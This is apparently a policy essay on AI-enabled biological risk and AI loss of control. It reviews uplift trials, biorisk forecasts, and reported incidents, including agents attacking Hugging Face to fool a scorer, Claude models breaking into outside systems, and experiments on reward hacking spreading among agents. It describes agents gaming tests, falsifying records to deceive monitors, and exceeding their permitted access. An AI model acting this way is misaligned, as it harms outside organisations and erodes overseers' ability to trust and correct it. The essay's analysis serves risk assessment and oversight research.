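In a benign exercise, Anthropic paired each of five biologists with someone skilled at using AI and gave the pairs 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. Graders could not reliably tell which plans came from the teams with specialists, and seven of the nine participants who were asked thought the task would have been impossible without the model. All five biologists had doctorates, so the exercise is evidence that AI can enable trained scientists to work in a neighboring specialty, but it provides little evidence about novices.

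Outsiders cannot easily check these conclusions. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic's judgment depended heavily on evaluations that require many people and are hard to repeat. A company also has reasons to understate the risk, because it wants to sell its models, and to overstate it, because it may benefit from a reputation for both power and caution.

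### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A good plan is useful only to someone who can carry it out. To test whether AI helps novices do laboratory work, the research group Active Site ran the largest laboratory trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked four hours a day in a fully equipped laboratory. Active Site randomly chose 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

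Both groups worked on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless substitute. Nobody taught them the techniques or gave them a procedure, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and advised on its design but had no authority over it.

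Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference, though it is better evidence that AI did not turn most novices into competent virologists.

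Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would finish. People who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and programming may therefore still overestimate how much it helps others with hands-on work.

The AI group did better on some measures of partial progress. In one task, keeping human cells alive and growing, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was about an 85% chance that AI helped at all. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

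The absolute success rates are hard to apply to a real attacker. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and didn't ask participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project, so the real process would be harder. But a determined attacker could work for longer than eight weeks and get help from others.

### Why strong test scores did not carry over to the laboratory

Novices did far better with AI when all the work was on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and software tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who had AI models, also mostly from the first half of 2025, were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The low end of that interval is almost the same as the high end of Active Site's, although the two studies measured success differently. The novices with AI also beat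 experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison.

The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. On a written test, a novice can do well by passing on the model's answer, so part of the measured uplift is the model's own score. In a laboratory, a person has to carry out the physical work, and can do it badly even when the model's answer is right.

Written troubleshooting questions also leave out part of the task, because they already describe the failed experiment in technical language and include the details that matter. A novice in a lab has to notice that something has gone wrong, decide which details to mention, and recognize when the reply is mistaken. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image, though an image would have shown the model what the person was looking at. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single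 AI model, probably because video is a better way to learn a physical technique.

The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often gave novices incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

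These explanations have different implications for the next ten years. Newer models can reduce errors in genetic sequences, and people are likely to get better at using AI with practice. Better interfaces could let a model watch someone work and correct them. None of this guarantees that novices will become reliable at lab work. But the models in the trial are now about a year and a half old, and Hong and colleagues cautioned against using the results to estimate the worst that current models could do. A policy meant to last until 2036 would need evidence that the practical barrier will hold for another ten years, and no trial of 2025 models can provide that.

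Measuring how much AI helps is also slow. Almost eight months passed between the first laboratory session and publication, so by the time a clear positive result appeared, developers might already have replaced the models tested, and others might have matched them with open-weight models. Steven Adler, who used to lead dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, gives an example in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's o1 four months after OpenAI previewed it, and anyone could download DeepSeek's model. Trials with safeguards removed overstate the help available from a well-protected commercial model, but they are a fair guide to an open-weight model, because users can remove its safeguards.

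### Design tools and automated laboratories

*Biological design tools* are AI models trained on biological data, such as protein sequences and structures, to predict how a molecule will behave or to design a new one. They speed up work on medicines and vaccines, but could also help a skilled attacker make an agent more dangerous than anything in nature. Using them has generally required expertise, so they have helped specialists more than novices.

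General AI models are starting to change that by running the tools for people. For its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio had OpenAI's model rebuild published tools from the scientific papers describing them. On average, the rebuilt versions achieved 82% of the originals' performance. SecureBio's scientists also found the model a real help to experts, who still had to supply judgment it lacked.

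General models are weaker at making biological predictions themselves. GPT-6 Astra fell short of the thresholds on all four tests that OpenAI now uses to check whether a model could help design new threats. On one, predicting how variants of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, no better than the 0.529 scored by the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A shortage of experimental data may keep progress on such predictions slow for both kinds of AI.

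Automation could matter more, because a robot does not need manual skill or years of practice. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three tasks that combine biology and software, including writing instructions for laboratory robots. Every agent outperformed the median human expert on all three. In three experiments, the researchers then ran instructions written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high on a real robot, which assembled DNA with the expected sequences. This was only one step in a long process, but the models had often misled Active Site's novices at a similar step.

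The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to prevent nuclear and biological catastrophes, expects automation to go much further. Teran summarizes its assessment in *A Critical Moment for AIxBio Safety and Security*. NTI thinks language models will probably be able to direct biological work at least as well as human experts within two to five years, and that automated laboratories may allow AI to do biological research with no human involvement within a decade. Teran gives no probabilities. The forecasts also cover only what will be technically possible, so most laboratories could still depend on people in 2036.

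An attacker would also have to buy an automated laboratory or get past the checks of a company that rents out its equipment. Automation would therefore make access a bigger barrier and skill a smaller one. Today a trained scientist may notice a suspicious experiment, but in a fully automated laboratory nobody would notice one unless the designers had built in a check. Such checks are easier to require while companies are still designing the equipment than after they have installed it around the world, which is an argument against waiting the full ten years.

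### Objections from skeptics

Skeptics have good evidence that tacit knowledge still matters. In Active Site's trial, 144 of the 153 novices failed to complete the core tasks despite having a laboratory, free materials and eight weeks. But in the same trial, more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, a skill that biologists had expected to require a mentor. In an earlier pilot by Anthropic with eight people and simpler tasks, everyone did surprisingly well, with or without AI. Some practical skills seem easier to learn than biologists assumed.

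The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some training may gain more from AI than novices because they can ask precise questions and judge the replies. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed the effect of AI, but they could examine this for only one task, and nobody in the trial had much experience. We would learn more about the danger from a large randomized trial with biology graduates than from another one with complete beginners.

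A second objection is that very few people want to cause a pandemic, and fewer still could obtain what they need. Adler accepts the first point and that materials may be a bigger obstacle than knowledge. Anthropic replies that synthetic DNA and standard equipment are getting cheaper, although screening DNA orders can preserve part of that barrier. It also cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programs. Those states already employ specialists, so they are a poor example of AI creating new attackers, though AI might speed up their work. The shortage of motivated attackers makes an attack less likely in any given year, but over ten years AI could increase the number of people capable of one, even if no more people want to carry one out.

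Other skeptics point out that the dangerous information is already public. The experiments largely account for this, because the comparison groups could search the internet, so the results show how much AI adds to public information. It added a lot on written biology tasks and in Anthropic's planning trials, but in the laboratory in 2025 it added little or nothing. A beginner who finds contradictory instructions online may not know which to trust. AI could help with that, but only when its answer is right.

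## Tests and incidents that bear on loss of control

Researchers can run controlled trials of biological uplift but not of loss of control, because a complete test would need a system that people could not stop. The evidence on loss of control comes from accidents and from experiments on behavior that might contribute to them.

For people to lose control of an AI system, that system would have to meet three conditions at once. It would have to pursue something its operators did not intend, keep going after they noticed or keep them from noticing, and have enough access to computers, money or machinery to cause serious harm. An agent that cheats on a programming test meets the first condition, but its operator can end the run.

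By late 2026, AI agents had repeatedly pursued unintended goals and had broken into outside organizations' systems while doing so. There was much less evidence that they could keep going when people tried to stop them, and the known damage was small.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of test software in a specified way and retrieve a hidden code. Some agents were given impossible tasks by mistake. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some discovered they could leave messages on an internal service they all used. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files over the next five days. About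 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype the company did not plan to release.

Early accounts, such as the one in The Decoder, described the agents as breaking into Hugging Face to steal answers. Wijk and colleagues found a different motive. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct code for any of their tasks. However, they wrongly expected the automated scorer to read the record of their actions and reject a code obtained improperly, so they looked for ways to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They were trying to get a passing grade, and nothing in this account suggests that they wanted power or survival for its own sake.

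The agents cooperated more than that motive seems to require. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the others, and one handed out hundreds of assignments. At the height of the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board took part. Their written reasoning showed that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined because they thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their "peers".

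The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied one week of activity. They could not run the prototype because OpenAI had deactivated it, and they relied on OpenAI's other models to read most of the transcripts. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their account. Their findings are good evidence of what the agents did that week, but weaker evidence of how OpenAI's training led them to do it.

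### Anthropic's four cases

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems. The company later found a fourth, from January, that the review had missed. All four happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside contractor. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, as is standard in such tests.

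In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. An unreleased research model concluded that it was inside a replica of the internet, and stopped when it realized its mistake. When Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the transcript, it usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped by chance.

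Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation, but it changed its view after further tests. Engineers reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognize that the system was real.

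In its September assessment, Anthropic therefore called the behavior *misaligned*, meaning contrary to what a model's developers want from it. It identified two faults, recklessness and a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way let the model continue. Nathan Calvin, a critic whose complaints appear in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), pointed to an earlier letter in which the company had told Congress that the incidents were not evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back.

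The assessment found no attempt to conceal evidence in any of the four cases, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. But that search started from signs of internet access, so it could easily have missed misbehavior confined to Anthropic's own computers. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. This is a reason for caution about relying on models' reports about themselves, though it is different from hiding evidence of an attack.

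Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access deliberately, not through faulty isolation, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions.

### An experiment on how cheating spreads

Controlled experiments can show how often agents misbehave and what prompts them, at least for milder forms of misbehavior, while a single incident cannot. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments on how cheating passes from one agent to another. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade code written specially to pass the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete properly. An honest agent therefore had to submit code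 that failed the test or report the problem.

The experiments covered 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it took part in. About 80% ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When these agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier submissions, each labeled as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. The increase came from one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions included that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams when the instructions left it out.

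The next table shows what happened once agents could see someone else's cheat.

| Situation | Share who cheated | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A teammate's accepted cheat was in the record | 94% | 4% with only honest work in the record |
| A note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% | 96% without the note |
| New problem, in the same conversation as an accepted cheat | 70% | 32% if the first record had been empty |
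| New problem, given to a fresh agent with the first agent's notes | 39% | 32% if the first record had been empty |
| Network of 256 agents, with at least one cheating neighbor | 44% | 2% with no cheating neighbor |

Catching cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of the 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the record had already marked as accepted.

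The comparison between neighbors in the networks is weaker evidence than the rest, because Vaid did not randomly choose which agents would have cheating neighbors. Agents were more likely to have one in later rounds, when they had also seen more honest teammates fail, and Vaid found that seeing honest failures made some agents cheat even when they saw no cheating. How much cheating spread also depended heavily on the task. On the networks' first problem, it rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, while none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

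Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission. If so, designers could prevent much of the copying by accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. But agents also copied cheats that were marked as rejected in the record, perhaps because a cheat showed them how to pass a test that honest code could not pass. Agents don't always copy cheats, however. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. That result is not enough to credit Anthropic's training in general, because Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

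The experiments matter mainly for how companies check their agents, since passing a faulty programming test is very different from escaping human control. Most checks examine one agent at a time, and most of the agents that cheated in Vaid's teams would have passed one.

### Persistence and reach

The agents that attacked Hugging Face developed some skills that would help a system avoid oversight. They built tools for altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small false sections. Whenever the agents gave a reason for falsifying records, it was to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. They showed no sign of trying to hide their written reasoning, which would have revealed the deception. But people investigating an incident read the same records, so a method that deceives a scorer could deceive them too.

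The attack had faded by 12 July, partly because it had revealed little about the scorer and partly because many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator the investigators identified. The attack therefore depended on computing time that OpenAI was providing, but we can't infer from how it ended what the agents would have done if someone had tried to shut them down.

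Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined this kind of risk in agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR judged that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal *rogue deployment*, in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission (METR progress report, 2026). A small rogue deployment could be easy to end once found, but finding it may be harder. Anthropic took until August to discover that a model had broken into other organizations' systems in January.

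The agents entered company servers and used stolen login details, and Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Mythos 5 tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, failed, and used a free email service instead. The published accounts of these incidents describe no injuries and no lasting control over money or physical equipment.

### A low risk that depends on limited ability

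*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) gave a rating of "very low, but not fully negligible" to the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a catastrophe. By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). These ratings are words rather than probabilities, so it is hard to say how large the change was.

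Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the rating on a series of claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. The company also considers severe hidden misalignment very unlikely. If a model did have such misalignment and it affected all of the model's behavior, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends heavily on the models either being too weak to do much harm in secret or not being severely misaligned.

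In October, METR examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the catastrophic risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to the safeguards or to training meant to make the models behave well. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one developed. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made METR think that monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

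The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although Jurkovic and colleagues state that it removed nothing and that they kept all their conclusions. Their agreement that the risk was low is therefore weaker confirmation than a full independent investigation would have been.

The reason for METR's agreement matters more to the ten-year argument than the agreement itself. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a company's models have a 10% chance of some dangerous hidden tendency. A model with that tendency has a 1% chance of being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and the safeguards would fail half the time. The risk is then

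0.10 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.0005

or 0.05%. If the chance that the model is capable enough rises to 50% and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 2.5%, which is fifty times as high. To keep it at the original level, better training and better safeguards would together have to reduce the other two factors fifty-fold.

AI companies are working hard to remove the limits that this protection depends on. Time horizons are doubling every few months, and recursive self-improvement could speed that up. Kinniment and colleagues found that capabilities are also getting harder to measure, so companies may not notice when a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognize tests more often, and have stronger covert capabilities, than it believes.

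Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that an AI takeover is unlikely for now because AI agents are much less reliable than they are capable, but expects that gap to close. More capable models would not necessarily be more dangerous, since they could also be better at monitoring other models, and better training could make harmful tendencies rarer. But someone has to develop and test these protections before agents' unreliability stops preventing a takeover.

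### The case that these were security failures

Many security specialists see the incidents as ordinary failures to contain software. Ross McKerchar took this view of both companies' disclosures in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, and concluded that precautions known for three decades still determine whether an intrusion succeeds. A lot of evidence supports this reading. The companies had told the models to hack something and had left connections open that they believed were closed. Anthropic had also removed the usual safeguards, and OpenAI had given some agents tasks with no legitimate solution, which reliably leads to cheating.

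Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect AI to change the world slowly, take a position between the security specialists and those who see a crisis of misalignment. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they argue that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They also point out that the agents' misbehavior became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. If that pattern continues, companies and governments will usually get a warning before a catastrophe.

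Anthropic's later tests give this view some support. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, and the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved similarly about 30% of the time. Anthropic also found that the blocking monitors it had since introduced would reliably have caught this behavior, and that the hacking safeguards on its released Fable 5 model would have done so in the three main cases.

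However, precautions work only if companies use them, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic ones. They also admit that they had paid too little attention to what can go wrong before a product is released. They say that controlling AI agents is still an unsolved problem, and that people will be able to control more capable agents only with enough investment in better methods. A rate of 30% is still high for a severely harmful action. Unusual permissions also explain the results of Vaid's experiments less well, because those agents had ordinary programming tools and explicit instructions not to cheat.

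If the incidents are security failures that engineering can prevent, a requirement to do that engineering is easier to write and cheaper to meet than a requirement to solve misalignment, so this reading does not obviously support waiting.

### Evidence that would separate the two readings

If the main problem was poor engineering, serious incidents per hour of agent work should fall as companies isolate their tests and remove impossible tasks, even as the agents grow more capable. If the models' tendencies are the deeper problem, similar behavior should keep appearing in new situations, including ordinary commercial work where nobody has asked the agent to hack anything. Counting incidents would not settle which explanation is right, because companies are running more agents and searching harder for misbehavior. The Decoder reported that METR has urged companies to log such incidents systematically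 and let independent researchers investigate the causes of the worst ones.

Better results on familiar tests would be weak evidence either way. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that training may teach models to do well on the tests used to judge them, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. In the incident Anthropic recreated, its newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their behavior there may be a poor guide to what they would do in a real system. Tests would be more informative if the training teams had never seen them and models could not tell them apart from real work.

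Companies could also test the causes directly. Anthropic did not find a single source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but adding training exercises on good behavior reduced such reasoning on a test it had kept separate. If developers could remove a fault by changing identifiable parts of training, and it did not return in later and more capable models, the case that it was an ordinary engineering problem would be much stronger. The more worrying interpretation would become more plausible if the fault kept returning in new forms, or if models learned to avoid the behavior only when they expected someone to check.

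The most useful evidence for a ten-year policy would show whether safeguards still work against capable agents. A company can instruct a model to secretly do something harmful in a safe environment, then measure how often its monitors notice and how quickly staff can stop it. Anthropic's own check had mixed results. One set of new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. If detection rates hold up as models improve, companies will no longer have to rely on weak models for safety. Without such tests, a long period with no known concealment could mean either that models concealed nothing or that they did so successfully.

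## How likely a catastrophe is within the decade

Published median estimates of the chance of a large human-caused epidemic mostly fall between 0.1% and 1.5% a year, or about 1% to 14% over ten years, depending on how capable AI becomes. Estimates of the chance that AI ends human civilization this century vary far more, from about one in 800 to one in five.

### Putting a number on something that has never happened

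No terrorist has ever caused a deadly epidemic, so researchers can't estimate the risk by counting past cases, as insurers do with car crashes. Instead, they define an event, with a threshold and a date, and ask people how probable it is. Often they ask again under a stated assumption, such as that AI has passed a certain test, and compare the median answers. Other researchers break the event into steps, estimate the probability of each, and multiply them.

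Neither method has many past cases to draw on, and the records are incomplete. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the nonprofit GovAI, counts about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it. Waiting for more data would not help much, because a decade without a large epidemic is likely whether the true risk is 0.3% a year (a 97% chance of no epidemic) or five times as high (86%).

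How a survey defines catastrophe can affect its estimates as much as the evidence does. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. They gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures. The highest figure, for AI with dangerous capabilities, was 21.5%, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85% or more, but they overlap, so the combined chance is lower. The survey's broad definition of catastrophe explains much of the alarm. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, but also $100 billion in damage or the collapse of something intangible, such as privacy, so an expert could give a high estimate without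 expecting anyone to die.

The panels are also small and divided. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cost $1 trillion. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

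### The 2025 biorisk forecast

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), the largest survey on AI and biological weapons, covered 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert gave the same baseline, a 0.3% chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median rose to 1.5% under one of 13 hypothetical AI capabilities they considered, in which AI could match a top team of virologists on SecureBio's written Virology Capabilities Test.

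Most participants expected that AI would not do that until after 2030. Williams and colleagues checked with SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. AI could probably also already answer long questions about creating biological threats, a second capability on the list.

The conditional forecast of 1.5% a year is not a reliable estimate of the current risk. An expert told to imagine AI passing the test five years early may reasonably infer that AI has also become good at guiding people through laboratory work, but models from o3's generation gave novices little or no measurable help in Active Site's laboratory. When Parry and colleagues surveyed their panel after o3 had passed the test, the median was still 0.3%. It fell to 0.2% once the panelists had seen the laboratory results.

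The forecasters would raise their estimate again if they saw better evidence of uplift. Their median would be 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, and 1.3% if half succeeded with AI. They expected only 11% of novices to succeed with AI in 2030. That figure could be too high or too low, because forecasters' past errors about AI have gone in both directions.

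The experts also thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports their forecasts for a world in which AI lets half of non-experts make a live influenza virus. Their median estimate of the annual risk in that world was 1.25% without new safeguards and 0.4%, close to the baseline, with them. The safeguards were demanding, however. Governments would require the most advanced models to be proprietary, ruling out open-weight releases. Companies would protect the models against users who try to trick them into giving dangerous help, and major economies would make sellers of synthetic DNA screen customers and orders.

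### From one year to ten

If the annual risk is *p*, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^10

| Scenario | Annual risk | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Parry and colleagues' panel, after the laboratory results | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Experts' baseline in the 2025 survey | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| Half of non-experts can make influenza, with safeguards | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| Half of non-experts can make influenza, without safeguards | 1.25% | 11.8% |
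| AI matches top virologists on the written test | 1.5% | 14.0% |

The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year and that each year is independent of the others. The first assumption is wrong if AI keeps improving. If the risk stayed at 0.3% for three years and then rose to 1.5% for seven, the ten-year total would be 10.8%. The experts were asked only about 2028, so applying their answers to 2036 is a guess.

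Assuming that each year's risk is independent matters less when the annual risk is this low. Suppose the experts' 1.5% is the average of two equally likely annual risks, zero and 3%. The ten-year risk is then 13.1% instead of 14%. An actual attack would change the risk in the following years more, by inspiring imitators or pushing governments to act.

In the two influenza rows, safeguards lower the ten-year risk by about eight percentage points, which is a rough measure of how much policy could matter. It is an upper estimate of the risk a ten-year delay would add in that scenario, because some companies already protect their models voluntarily and some DNA sellers already screen orders.

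### Righetti's model

Righetti's model combines separate estimates into an overall risk, so readers can see the reasoning behind its result, which a survey median doesn't show. It covers only the risk that "lone wolves", his term for one to five people acting without a state or terrorist organization, will engineer a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. It leaves out larger groups, state programs and agents such as anthrax, so the total biological risk should be higher.

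The model starts with the number of people who could afford the equipment. It then estimates what share could make a known virus in a working laboratory, what share of those could also obtain the materials and avoid detection, and how many would try. The table gives Righetti's central values for the case without advanced AI help, with their product in the last row.

| | Biologists with a laboratory PhD | People with a science or engineering bachelor's degree | Others |
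|---|---|---|---|
| Number worldwide with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Of those, could overcome the practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Chance of an attack each year | 0.59% | 0.16% | 0.03% |

The total chance of an attack is a little under 0.8% a year. Righetti gives an attack about a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, because the virus might not spread well among people, so the annual risk of an epidemic is 0.15%. Most of that risk comes from the small group of trained biologists.

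Righetti then supposes that AI crosses two thresholds. In a randomized trial, it lets an extra 10% of science graduates make an influenza virus within three months. It also helps them write attack plans that a panel of security specialists rates as satisfactory. The three-month limit matters because AI that helped only the most patient novices would add little risk. He estimates that only about 8% of attackers who put in a month of work would continue for a year.

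In this scenario, the graduates' success rate in the laboratory rises from 1% to 11%, and the biologists' rate doubles to 40%. The number of people able to carry out an attack grows from about 89,000 to 981,000, and most of the risk comes from people without a doctorate. The annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and the chance over ten years rises from 1.5% to roughly 10%. Righetti's 90% range for the higher annual figure is 0.15% to 13%.

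Doubling any input for all three groups doubles the result, so the inputs Righetti is least sure of matter most. For the chance of an epidemic, he is least sure what share of capable people would try. His range for that share spans a factor of 100 among both biologists and graduates, compared with a factor of four for the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic. He also assumes that graduates and others become twice as likely to try once AI makes success more likely. Without that assumption, the central values give an annual risk of about 0.7%, and nearly half of the increase disappears. Tests of AI models cannot measure how many people want to cause an epidemic, though intelligence agencies may have useful private evidence.

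The severity of the epidemic is about as uncertain. Righetti assumes that a successful attack would kill 2.5 million people, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. He estimates 2,000 expected deaths a year without the AI help and 14,000 with it. The additional 12,000 deaths amount to a loss of about $100 billion a year at the value the US government places on a life. These death figures are probably too low as averages, because Righetti reports the median of many simulations, which gives little weight to the few with enormous death tolls. Multiplying an annual risk of 1.05% by 2.5 million deaths gives about 26,000 deaths a year. If AI could also help people find more dangerous viruses, his estimate of the annual risk would rise only slightly, to 1.3%, but the expected deaths would reach 52,000.

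Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and made their own estimates. Their median annual risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. They had read Righetti's reasoning first, which probably pulled their answers toward his. He also helped write the 2025 survey and used its answers for several of the model's inputs, so the model and the survey do not independently confirm each other.

### Smaller disasters and much larger ones

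In the ninth wave of LEAP, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about any AI-driven event, biological or not, that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by the end of 2050, superforecasters 70% and the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happens by then, there is a 25% chance it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance it happens by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives an overall chance of roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

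A single airliner crash could meet the threshold of 50 deaths. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They ranked transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower. The 31% is therefore good evidence that experts expect serious accidents within ten years, but it is little evidence about pandemics or loss of control. An AI disaster with a million deaths or $100 billion in damage would count in both LEAP and the MIT study. LEAP covers a much broader range of events, yet its experts gave them a lower chance by 2031 than MIT's experts gave to catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone by 2030. The two studies used different panels, and MIT reported averages instead of medians, but MIT's inclusion of intangible harms probably explains much of the gap.

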